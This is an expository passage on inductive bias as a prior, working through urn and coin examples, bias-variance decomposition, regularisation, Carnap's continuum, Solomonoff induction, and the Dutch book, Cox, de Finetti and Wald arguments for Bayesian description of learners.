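Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) identifies a learner's inductive bias with its prior. In its example, an urn holds ten balls, each red or white. Someone draws three without putting them back, and all three are red. The probability that the fourth is also red can be 2/7, 4/5 or 1/2, depending on what one believed about the urn before the first draw.

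One learner believes the urn started with five red balls and five white ones. Three red balls have been drawn, so two of the remaining seven are red, and the probability that the next ball is red is 2/7.

Another believes that someone picked a number p at random between 0 and 1, then made each ball red with probability p. For a given p, the probability of drawing k red balls in a row is p^k. Averaging this over all values of p gives

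∫₀¹ p^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/4 and four have probability 1/5. The probability of a fourth red after three is (1/5) / (1/4) = 4/5.

A third learner believes that someone tossed a fair coin for each ball to decide its colour. The balls already drawn then carry no information about the others, and the answer is 1/2. (Yudkowsky's essay has a monkey fill the urn and pick red with probability 1/4, in which case the answer is 1/4.)

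Before the first draw, all three learners give red a probability of 1/2 on any single draw. They disagree only about sequences of draws.

| Belief about the urn | Red on any one draw | Three reds in a row | Four reds in a row | Fourth red after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five balls of each colour | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |
| One unknown p for all balls | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| A fair coin for each ball | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

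In a follow-up, *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky describes a prior as a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations. This distribution determines the learner's first prediction and its predictions after any record of observations. A prior over hypotheses also gives a distribution over sequences, since P(d), the denominator of Bayes' rule, is the probability of a sequence averaged over the hypotheses. Someone who thinks the three stories about the urn are equally probable can average the rows of the table. After three reds, they assign the stories probabilities of 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11, and a fourth red a probability of 0.62.

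A strong prior lets a learner reach firm conclusions quickly. After five reds, the first learner is certain that the other five balls are white, while the second still expects red with probability 6/7. If the first learner is right about the urn, it has learned the color of every remaining ball from five draws. But Bayes' rule gives it no posterior if a sixth red ball is drawn, because the learner had assigned that event a probability of zero.

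### Why bias matters most when data are few

A statistical formula separates the error caused by a learner's wrong assumptions from the error caused by its sensitivity to its particular data. Suppose that y depends on x through an unknown function f, and that each observation includes random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learner receives n observations and returns a function h, which it uses to predict y at a new value of x. The formula gives the average squared error of this prediction, E[(y − h)²], over all the samples the learner might have received and all the values the new y might take.

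First split the error into two parts, y − h = (y − f) + (f − h), and square it. This gives two squares and a cross term, 2(y − f)(f − h). The cross term averages to zero, because y − f is the noise in the new observation, which has mean zero and is independent of the data that produced h. What remains is

E[(y − h)²] = σ² + E[(f − h)²].

Now write h̄ for the learner's average prediction at x over all possible samples, and split again: f − h = (f − h̄) + (h̄ − h). The first part is a fixed number and the second averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes again. The result is

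expected error = σ² + (f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²].

The three terms are the noise, which no learner can reduce; the squared statistical bias; and the variance, which measures how much the learner's answer changes from one sample to another.

Griffiths illustrates the formula with three learners that fit curves to points by least squares, choosing the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. One fits a straight line, one a quadratic and one an eighth-degree polynomial. The true function is a quadratic. Griffiths generated 100 samples of ten points each and gave every sample to all three learners.

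The straight lines were fairly similar to one another, but their average was clearly different from the true curve, so this learner had high statistical bias and low variance. The average of the eighth-degree curves was close to the true curve, but the curves varied greatly from sample to sample because each one followed the noise in its ten points. The quadratics had low bias and low variance. With samples of 100 points, the variance of the eighth-degree learner was hardly larger than that of the quadratic learner.

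A least-squares curve with k adjustable coefficients has an average variance of kσ²/n at the data points, where n is the number of points and σ² is the noise variance. A line has two coefficients, a quadratic three and an eighth-degree polynomial nine. With ten points, their variances are 0.2σ², 0.3σ² and 0.9σ², though the eighth-degree curve's variance can be much higher between the points. With 100 points, they are 0.02σ², 0.03σ² and 0.09σ². If the true curve is quadratic, the line's statistical bias does not shrink in this way, because no line can match a quadratic.

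A restrictive hypothesis space therefore helps most when data are scarce, provided that it suits the problem. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that harder problems call for a stronger inductive bias. Griffiths connects the trade-off between statistical bias and variance with a dispute in cognitive science. Some researchers, such as Noam Chomsky on language, think that people have strong, domain-specific biases. They emphasise how little data learners get, which makes variance the main danger. Researchers who favour weak, general biases emphasise how many different things one mechanism has to learn, so they see statistical bias as the main danger.

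### Replacing the choice of degree with a prior

The three curve-fitters are also simple Bayesian learners. If the noise is Gaussian, the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors has the highest likelihood. If the prior gives every curve in the hypothesis space equal probability, it does not affect the ranking, so the least-squares curve is also the most probable. The eighth-degree learner does badly because its prior wrongly treats violently oscillating curves as being as probable as gentle ones. It therefore chooses an oscillating curve whenever one fits the points most closely.

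The learner can keep all eighth-degree polynomials in its hypothesis space, instead of choosing a degree, and give higher priors to those with small coefficients. Let θₖ be the coefficient of x^k. Griffiths gives each θₖ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation αβ^k. Because β is less than 1, the prior narrows as k increases, so the learner expects the coefficients of higher powers to be closer to zero.

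To find the most probable curve, multiply the likelihood by the prior. Apart from constants, the posterior is

exp(−Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² / 2σ²) × exp(−Σ θₖ² / 2(αβ^k)²),

where the first sum runs over the data points and the second over the coefficients. The posterior is largest when the two sums in the exponents are together as small as possible. Multiplying them by 2σ² shows that the most probable curve is the one that minimises

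Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² + σ² Σ θₖ² / (αβ^k)².

The first term is the ordinary sum of squared errors. The second penalises large coefficients and comes entirely from the prior. With β = 1/2, the penalty on θ₈ is 2^14, or 16,384, times the penalty on an equally large θ₁. Statisticians call adding such a penalty regularisation, and they used penalised least squares for practical reasons whether or not they thought of it as Bayesian. Training a neural network often includes a similar penalty on its squared weights, called weight decay. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as acting like a Gaussian prior.

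Estimating a single coefficient, θ, shows when the penalty helps. Suppose that a learner measures θ directly n times, that each measurement has noise of variance 1, and that the prior for θ has mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable value of θ is then the average measurement multiplied by n/(n + 1). After one measurement, the estimate is half the measured value. Halving reduces the variance of the estimate from 1 to 1/4 but introduces a statistical bias of θ/2 toward 0. If the true θ is 0.5, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.31. If the true θ is 3, which the prior makes very improbable, the error rises to 2.5. After 100 measurements, the prior has little effect in either case. The average alone has an error of 0.01, and the shrunk estimate has an error of 0.0098 if θ is 0.5 and 0.0107 if θ is 3.

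The same thing happens with curves. Each new point adds to the sum of squared errors, while the penalty for a given curve stays the same. Enough data can therefore lead the learner to any eighth-degree polynomial, however improbable it seemed at first.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such graded preferences soft inductive biases and argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He compared an unpenalised quadratic, an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, and a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the order of the coefficient. On three problems of varying complexity, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size. Goldblum and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that a single penalised polynomial matched a low-degree one when data were scarce and a high-degree one when data were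 abundant.

Wilson also cites work on molecules, whose properties do not change when one rotates them. A learner with a soft preference for ignoring rotation often did as well as one that had to ignore it, and did much better on problems where the symmetry was only approximate. These results make a good case against imposing restrictions that one is unsure about, but they depend on choosing a suitable preference. The 15th-degree polynomials with and without a penalty had the same hypothesis space and differed only in the preference that the penalty expressed.

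### How data overcome a prior

With coin tosses, one can calculate exactly how much data it takes to outweigh a prior. Let p be the coin's probability of landing heads. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for p. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of p is equally plausible. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its probability between 0.40 and 0.60, which might suit an ordinary-looking coin from someone's pocket.

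If the coin lands heads h times and tails t times, the likelihood is p^h × (1 − p)^t. Multiplying this by the prior only adds h and t to the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t). The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of that distribution,

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

The prior therefore has the same effect on the prediction as a heads and b tails added to the record.

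After 4 heads in 5 tosses, the learner with the flat prior gives heads a probability of 5/7, or 0.71, and the learner with the Beta(50, 50) prior gives it 54/105, or 0.51. After 400 heads in 500 tosses, the probabilities are 401/502, or 0.80, and 450/600, or 0.75. The share of heads is the same, but the gap between the learners has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05. It falls below 0.01 after 4,000 heads in 5,000 tosses.

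Which learner is closer to the truth after five tosses depends on the coin. If the coin is fair, the learner with the flat prior is off by 0.21 and the other by 0.01. If it lands heads 80% of the time, their errors are 0.09 and 0.29, respectively.

The formula also shows how a learner can acquire a prior from experience. A learner that starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees 49 heads and 49 tails has a posterior of Beta(50, 50), which then serves as its prior for the next toss. Its later predictions would be the same if it had started with Beta(50, 50), so nobody could tell from them whether the prior was innate or learned. Some human priors must be learned, such as expectations about how much films earn. Griffiths describes a study in which he and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a total from a single figure, such as the final takings of a film that had earned $40 million so far. A learner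 can also work out a suitable prior from many earlier tasks of the same kind.

### Carnap's continuum of inductive methods

In 1952 Rudolf Carnap arranged a whole range of learners along a single line. He assumed that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability, a property called exchangeability, and that all the possible outcomes are equally probable at the start. For a coin, his rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

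(h + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where h is the number of heads in n tosses. The number λ can be anything from zero to infinity, and it measures how much evidence the learner needs before it moves away from 1/2. For any λ between these extremes, the rule agrees with a Beta(λ/2, λ/2) prior, so the two learners above have λ = 2 and λ = 100.

| λ | After 4 heads in 5 | After 400 heads in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
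| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0, the learner predicts heads with a probability equal to the observed share of heads. This seems natural after 500 tosses, but after a single toss it makes the learner certain that the next will turn out the same way. At the other end, where λ is infinite, the learner learns nothing from what it observes. Someone who believes that a separate coin toss decided the colour of each ball in the urn is at this end, and someone who believes in one unknown p is at λ = 2. Someone who believes the urn holds five balls of each colour is not on the line, because Carnap excluded negative values of λ, for which each red ball makes another red less likely. His formula does give this person's answer of 2/7 at λ = −10.

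No value of λ is best for every coin, and choosing the best one for a particular coin requires already knowing p, its probability of landing heads. Carnap calculated that the expected squared error is smallest when λ is p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)², however many tosses there are. This is about 1.8 for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, 99 for one that lands heads 55% of the time, and infinite for a fair coin.

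Treating all possibilities equally does not settle which prior to use, because, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out, there is more than one way to do it. In his example, there are 100 emeralds, each green or blue. A learner can give every sequence of colours the same probability, which prevents learning just as equal weights on the oatmeal labellings did. Or it can give the same probability to each possible number of green emeralds, from 0 to 100. It then learns quickly, and if the first 99 emeralds are green, it gives the last a probability of 100/101 of being green.

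### When differing priors converge

The learners with λ = 2 and λ = 100 will eventually agree about any coin. In general, whether two learners eventually agree depends on which possibilities each rules out completely.

Suppose a learner averages the predictions of a list of hypotheses, one of which has a prior of w. The probability the learner gives to any sequence is the sum of the probabilities the hypotheses give it, each multiplied by that hypothesis's prior, so it is at least w times the probability that this one gives. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses this fact to limit how much a poor prior can worsen predictions. The loss on each prediction is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a prediction of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a confident mistake has a loss of many. Over a sequence of any length, the learner's total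 loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) bits. This limit is about 10 bits for a prior of 1/1,000 and about 20 for one in a million, but there is no limit if the prior is zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about agreement in 1962. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, states it for two learners who watch the same endless sequence. If the second learner gives a positive probability to every event that the first does, then the first gives probability 1 to their opinions merging. Merging is a strong condition, because it requires the largest difference between their probabilities for any event to shrink to zero.

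The theorem does not guarantee quick agreement. Suppose one person gives "all emeralds are green" a prior of 0.999 and "all emeralds are grue" a prior of 0.001, and another person does the reverse. Neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, so the theorem applies, but no emerald examined before 2040 can change either person's odds.

Learners may never come to agree if one of them has assigned zero probability to something that happens. The simplest case is someone who is certain that a coin is fair and still predicts heads with probability 1/2 after a million heads. A prior that covers every possible bias of the coin can also contain zeros. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. Suppose a second learner's prior reserves 1/1,000 for that hypothesis and spreads the rest evenly. After 100,000 heads in a row,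 both learners are almost sure that the next toss will be heads, but the first gives a probability of about 1/2 that the next 100,000 tosses will all be heads, while the second gives about 0.995.

They disagree even more about the claim that the coin will land heads forever. The second learner now gives this a probability of 0.99. The first gives it zero and always will, because a flat density puts no probability on the single point p = 1. Every value of λ above zero in Carnap's continuum has the same consequence, so a learner of this kind can never come to believe a universal law about an endless sequence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever the condition of Blackwell and Dubins fails for two learners, the first must give positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

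### A penalty on flexible models

Many people feel that a learner should prefer simple hypotheses. In Bayesian comparisons between models, part of this preference arises without anyone putting it into the prior on purpose. A model here is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters, such as all quadratics. Its marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over its parameters with their prior as weights:

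P(d | M) = ∫ P(d | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

Bayes' rule uses this number as the likelihood when the competing hypotheses are whole models.

A model in which a coin is fair gives each of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses a probability of 1/32. A more flexible model, in which the probability of heads is unknown and has a flat prior, gives 1/6 to five heads and 1/6 to five tails. It gives 1/30 to each of the ten sequences in which one toss differs from the rest, and 1/60 to each of the other twenty. Each model's probabilities must add up to one, so a model that makes some data more probable has to make other data less probable. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) explains the penalty on flexibility in this way.

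If the coin lands heads three times in five, the flexible model contains a value, p = 0.6, that fits the data better than p = 0.5 does. The fair model still has the higher marginal likelihood, 1/32 against 1/60, because most values of p fit this record badly. With four heads the two models are almost level, at 1/32 and 1/30. With 400 heads in 500 tosses the flexible model wins by a factor of more than 10^40. (A similar preference for narrow hypotheses, the size principle, appears in learning a concept from examples drawn from it at random.)

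The penalty does not depend on the number of parameters as such. In a standard textbook, Christopher Bishop uses the marginal likelihood to choose the degree of a polynomial, and an intermediate degree scores highest. Wilson argues that this result comes from a poor prior, under which the coefficients of high powers are expected to be as large as those of low powers, so typical polynomials of high degree look nothing like the data. With a prior that shrinks the coefficients of higher powers, the marginal likelihood could be highest for a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had found this for a different family of curves in 2000.

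So the penalty is automatic only once someone has chosen a prior for the parameters. According to *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), the marginal likelihood, unlike the posterior, stays highly sensitive to the prior even when the data are strong. Suppose the data fix a parameter's value precisely, well inside a broad prior. Making the prior ten times as wide hardly changes the posterior, but it leaves about a tenth as much prior probability near that value, so the marginal likelihood falls about tenfold.

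A high marginal likelihood does not ensure good predictions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi et al., 2022) gives examples in which the model with the highest marginal likelihood is not the one that generalises best. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were before the model had learned anything, so a model with a vague prior can score badly and still predict very well after learning from the data.

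### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to build simplicity into the prior itself, for every pattern that a computer can produce. Imagine a computer that receives random binary digits as its program, and ask how likely it is to print a sequence that starts with x. A particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the prior for x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ), with the sum running over all programs whose output starts with x.

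A sequence gets a high prior if a short program prints it, or if many programs do, not counting programs that differ only in useless digits added to the end. Neth compares two continuations of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines in Python. One that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and several more lines. A learner with this prior should therefore expect another zero.

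But the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction and "zeros for ever" takes many lines to write. A learner that measured length in that language would predict a one after ten zeros. Goodman made the same argument with the colour words "green" and "grue".

The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Suppose an interpreter for language B can be written in language A using 200 binary digits. Every program in B then has an equivalent in A that is at most 200 digits longer, so A's prior for any sequence is at least 2^(−200) times B's. By the same reasoning as for Sterkenburg's limit, a learner that uses A loses at most 200 bits more than one that uses B. This difference is negligible for a sequence of a million digits, but for a sequence of fifty digits the bound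 doesn't even guarantee that the learner does better than random guessing, which loses only fifty bits.

Supporters of the approach accept this limitation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write that for a short sequence one can always find a language that predicts any continuation one likes. They propose placing existing knowledge, ideally all of science, before the new data, so that the sequence is never short. That may well reduce the problem, but then most of the inductive bias comes from the accumulated knowledge instead of the universal prior, which was supposed to supply it. Sterkenburg adds that the difference between two languages' results is limited only once both languages are fixed. If one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the languages, the difference can be as large as one likes.

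No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, and an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that no computable prior can learn to predict every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's can. For any learner with a computable prior, a program can generate a sequence by calculating the learner's predictions and always choosing a next digit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 1/2. The learner will never predict this sequence better than by guessing. An endless row of zeros is such a sequence for the learner that treats every digit as a fair coin toss. Putnam published the argument in 1963 against Carnap, whom he took to be looking for a universal method of induction.

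Neth derives a dilemma from this. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior answer the objection about language by pointing out that all versions of the prior converge in the long run, and the objection about computability by pointing out that the prior can be approximated. But each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may do so for different sequences. The condition for convergence can then fail, and two approximations based on different languages may disagree forever.

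Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the prior works. Solomonoff's learner is reliable because it gives a positive weight to every computable hypothesis, and the proof of this doesn't depend on which hypotheses get the larger weights. Any prior over an infinite list of programs must give very little weight to nearly all of the long ones, because the weights cannot add up to more than one, but a few long programs can still have large weights.

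Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make a related distinction between the richness of a set of hypotheses and the simplicity of an individual hypothesis. Statistical learning theory supports one preference for simplicity, because guarantees like the one for empirical risk minimisation are stronger when the hypothesis space is less rich. A further result supports penalising hypotheses from richer spaces, for instance when the learner considers lines, then quadratics, then cubics. Both theorems concern sets of hypotheses. According to the paper, no such theorem links the simplicity of an individual hypothesis to success on new cases, and calling the hypothesis "simple" hides the assumption that such a link exists.

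Wilson relies on a guarantee that might seem to supply it. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the n examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the data + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where P(h) is the prior. Take 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. For a hypothesis with a prior of 2^(−10), which one might give to a program ten digits long, the last term is 0.07. For one with a prior of 2^(−100) it is 0.19. Short programs seem to come with a better guarantee. But as Wilson himself notes, the bound holds for any prior, including one that leaves out the truth, as long as nobody adjusts it to the data. Someone who had given the larger prior to a long and complicated program would get the better guarantee for that program instead. The bound is small only for a hypothesis that has a high prior and also fits the data, and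 whether short programs fit depends on the problem.

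## Why learners are described in Bayesian terms, and the objections

ID3 grows a decision tree without computing a posterior, and a child who learns the word "dog" presumably doesn't apply Bayes' rule to a list of meanings. Researchers still describe such learners by a prior and a likelihood. Some of their arguments for doing so concern how anyone ought to reason, and others concern how a researcher may describe a learner, regardless of how the learner works internally.

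### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, although the person who accepts it finds each bet fair. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 used the idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Someone whose degree of belief in a claim is a should accept $100 × a as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true.
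2. If her degrees of belief break the rules of probability, one can make a Dutch book out of bets that she should accept.
3. Nobody should be open to a Dutch book.
4. Therefore, her degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.30 that it will not. She pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it does not. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she loses $5 whether or not it rains. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that no finite set of bets priced this way can guarantee a loss for someone whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

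This covers beliefs at a single moment. David Lewis and Paul Teller supplied a further argument to show that beliefs should change by Bayes' rule. Take the two bags from earlier, with 80% red balls in A and 20% in B, and a learner who thinks them equally probable. Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.8 after a red ball, but this learner plans to move only to 0.6. Before the draw, a bookmaker who knows the plan sells him, for $80, a bet that pays $100 if the bag is A, with a refund if the ball is white. The price is fair by the learner's present beliefs. If the ball is red, the bookmaker buys an identical bet from him for $60, so the two bets cancel and the learner is $20 down. If the bookmaker also makes a side bet with him before the draw, at even odds, in which the learner wins $10 on red and loses $10 on white, the learner loses $10 overall whichever colour comes up.

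But someone open to a sure loss may never suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. She is also open to a sure gain. If a careless customer buys both weather bets from her at the same prices, she ends up $5 ahead. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book".

Some philosophers reply with an argument that doesn't involve money. James Joyce proposed in 1998 that degrees of belief should be as close to the truth as possible, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Closeness can be measured by adding up the squared errors. Suppose someone has a belief of 0.75 that it will rain and 0.30 that it will stay dry. Their total error is 0.1525 if it rains and 1.0525 if it stays dry. Beliefs of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to one, have errors of 0.15125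 and 1.05125. The second pair is closer to the truth in either case, so accuracy gives no reason to hold the first.

The conclusion holds given this reply, but it is a standard for how beliefs should behave, and people don't fully meet it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1972 that people judging probabilities often neglected how common the possibilities were to begin with, which Bayes' rule requires them to take into account. No human is fully coherent either, because that would require certainty about every logical truth.

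Coherence also allows almost any prior. The three learners who saw three red balls drawn from an urn were all coherent, though they gave a fourth red ball probabilities of 2/7, 4/5 and 1/2. A learner could therefore meet the requirement of the Dutch book argument and have nearly any inductive bias.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox published a different argument in 1946 and developed it in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). He asked what any numerical system for reasoning about plausibility would have to look like, without assuming that the numbers are probabilities. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives a careful version of the premises:

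1. The plausibility of a claim, given some state of information, is a single real number.
2. Plausibilities respect logic, so that equivalent claims are equally plausible.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and does not rise when that of A rises.
4. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B. It increases continuously with each of them.
5. The possible values leave no gaps, and three claims can take any combination of these values.

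One can therefore rescale the plausibilities to numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the ordinary rules of probability, which imply Bayes' rule.

Much of the proof rests on the fact that "A and B and C" must have the same plausibility whether one joins B and C first or A and B first. If F is the function that combines two plausibilities in premise 4, this means that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). An old theorem shows that any continuous, increasing function with this property is multiplication on some other scale, just as adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. This gives the product rule. A similar argument shows that the plausibility of "not A", once rescaled, must be one minus that of A.

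Critics have attacked the first and last premises. Glenn Shafer and others describe uncertainty with two numbers, one for how far the evidence supports a claim and one for how far it supports the claim's denial. Someone who knows nothing about whether there is life near the star Sirius can then give both a low number, whereas a single probability of 1/2 doesn't distinguish ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. Van Horn answers that nobody is ever completely ignorant and that one number is simpler to use in decisions. This answer appeals to convenience and may not persuade doubtful readers.

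The last premise caused a more technical dispute. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* describes a system for a finite set of possibilities that meets strong versions of Cox's other conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern adds that the assumption needed to repair the proof can hold only if there are infinitely many possibilities. Van Horn replies that there can be infinitely many states of information even when the number of claims is finite. For example, the plausibility that an atom will decay within an hour depends on its measured half-life, which can take any value in a continuous range. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) reaches a conclusion similar to Cox's for finite problems, from different premises. But *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) observes that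 no proof then available covered both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces of functions used in modern Bayesian statistics.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a reasoner who accepts its premises must use probabilities. This result would not apply to a nearest-neighbour program, which neither accepts premises nor assigns plausibilities that could violate them.

### What forecasts imply about priors

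Another argument requires nothing of a learner except forecasts. Suppose that after every possible record, including the empty one, a learner gives a probability to each possible next observation, and that these probabilities add up to one each time. Then exactly one probability distribution over endless sequences yields all of those forecasts. For discrete outcomes, one finds the probability of any finite sequence by multiplying the forecasts along the way:

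P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

The general result is the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) uses it as the starting point for building Bayesian models from forecasts alone. By a prior, Yudkowsky means a distribution over whole sequences, so every such forecaster has a prior in this sense.

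One may fairly object that this only restates the learner's forecasting rule. If a learner gives the first outcome probability 1/2 and then always gives probability 0.8 to a repeat of the previous outcome, its distribution over sequences contains the same information as that rule, in a longer form. Most people who talk about a learner's prior mean something more useful, namely probabilities for hidden facts such as a coin's chance of landing heads.

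De Finetti's theorem provides these if the learner's distribution is exchangeable, as Carnap assumed, so that HHT, HTH and THH, for example, all have the same probability. The argument for a coin then runs:

1. A learner's forecasts cover an endless sequence of tosses.
2. The distribution they imply is exchangeable.
3. Therefore, there is exactly one prior π over p, the coin's chance of heads, such that the probability of any sequence with h heads and t tails is ∫ p^h (1 − p)^t dπ(p).

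The learner predicts exactly as if it held that prior and updated it by Bayes' rule. For example, a program might forecast heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, with no mention of a prior in its code. It gives k heads in a row a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(k + 1). Averaging p^k over a flat prior on p, the coin's probability of heads, gives the same result, and no other prior matches it for every k. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) concludes that coherent exchangeable prediction is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution.

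The prior describes how the learner uses information, not how the data arose. Fortini and Petrone make this point with an urn of unknown composition. The learner forecasts as if someone had first picked the composition at random, although nobody did.

Fortini and Petrone also state two conditions on forecasts that together are equivalent to exchangeability. Each forecast may depend on which outcomes occurred but not on their order, and at any point the next two outcomes must be equally probable in either order. The first condition can hold without the second. If only the first forecast of the program above is changed, from 1/2 to 0.9, every forecast still depends only on the counts. But heads then tails has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30, while tails then heads has probability 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03, so no prior over p produces these forecasts.

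The theorem also requires the sequence to be endless. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that it is false in general for finite sequences. Suppose a learner believes that an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn without replacement, and treats all orders alike. The learner gives the first two draws both being red a probability of 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9. If a prior over p gives red a probability of 1/2 on one draw, then it gives two reds a probability equal to the average of p². This is at least 1/4, because the average of a square is never below the square of the average, so no such prior can produce 2/9. The learner is still Bayesian, but with hypotheses about the contents of an urn instead of a constant chance.

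Many real learners fail the test simply because order affects them. People often weight recent events more heavily, and a program that adjusts its parameters after each example can end up with different parameters if the examples come in a different order. Whether language models' forecasts are exchangeable has to be tested by experiment. Defenders of the argument reply that similar theorems hold for weaker symmetries. For example, if the probability a learner gives a sequence depends only on the first outcome and the number of each kind of transition, such as heads to tails, then under suitable conditions a theorem gives a prior over the chances of each transition. The learner that expects repeats has this symmetry. Fortini and Petrone show that some step-by-step algorithms, including a form of gradient descent, are Bayesian learning rules that become exchangeable only in the long run. These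 replies extend the argument considerably, but someone has to find and check the relevant symmetry for each new learner.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Many learners give only answers, not probabilities. For these, Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s offers another way to arrive at a prior. For example, a learner that sees one ball from one of the two bags and must name the bag has four possible rules, not counting random mixtures of them.

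| Rule | Error rate if the bag is A | Error rate if the bag is B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0 | 1 |
| Always answer B | 1 | 0 |
| A after red, B after white | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B after red, A after white | 0.8 | 0.8 |

One rule dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the truth is and better for some truth. The third rule dominates the fourth. No rule dominates any of the first three, and statisticians call such rules admissible. In its simplest form, the argument is:

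1. There are finitely many possible truths, and no loss is infinite.
2. The learner's rule is admissible.
3. Therefore, there is a prior for which no other rule has a lower expected loss.

The reason can be seen by plotting every rule, including random mixtures, with its error under A on the horizontal axis and its error under B on the vertical axis. The points fill a convex region, and the admissible rules lie on its lower left edge. Every point on that edge lies on a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of A and B in a prior for which that rule is best. The third rule is at a corner, where many such lines are possible, so it is best for every prior on A from 0.2 to 0.8. Always answering A is best if the prior is 0.8 or more.

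The converse nearly holds. Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, in the finite case, every rule that is best for a prior with no zero probabilities is admissible.

With infinitely many possible truths, the theorem can fail unless further conditions hold. One version assumes that the truth lies in a closed and bounded region and that losses and likelihoods vary smoothly enough. Suppose a learner estimates an unknown number θ from n measurements with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and its loss is the squared error. The plain average is admissible, yet it is not the best estimate for any prior, only a limit of such estimates. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance K, the best estimate is the average times nK/(nK + 1), which approaches the plain average as K grows. But a limit of Bayesian estimates is not always admissible.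 Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when a learner estimates three or more such numbers together, another rule dominates the plain averages, even though they are still a limit of Bayesian estimates.

Duanmu and Roy restore a tight connection by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. They prove that a rule comes within an infinitely small amount of the best possible performance under some such prior if and only if no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every case. However, these priors do not closely resemble anything a learner might believe.

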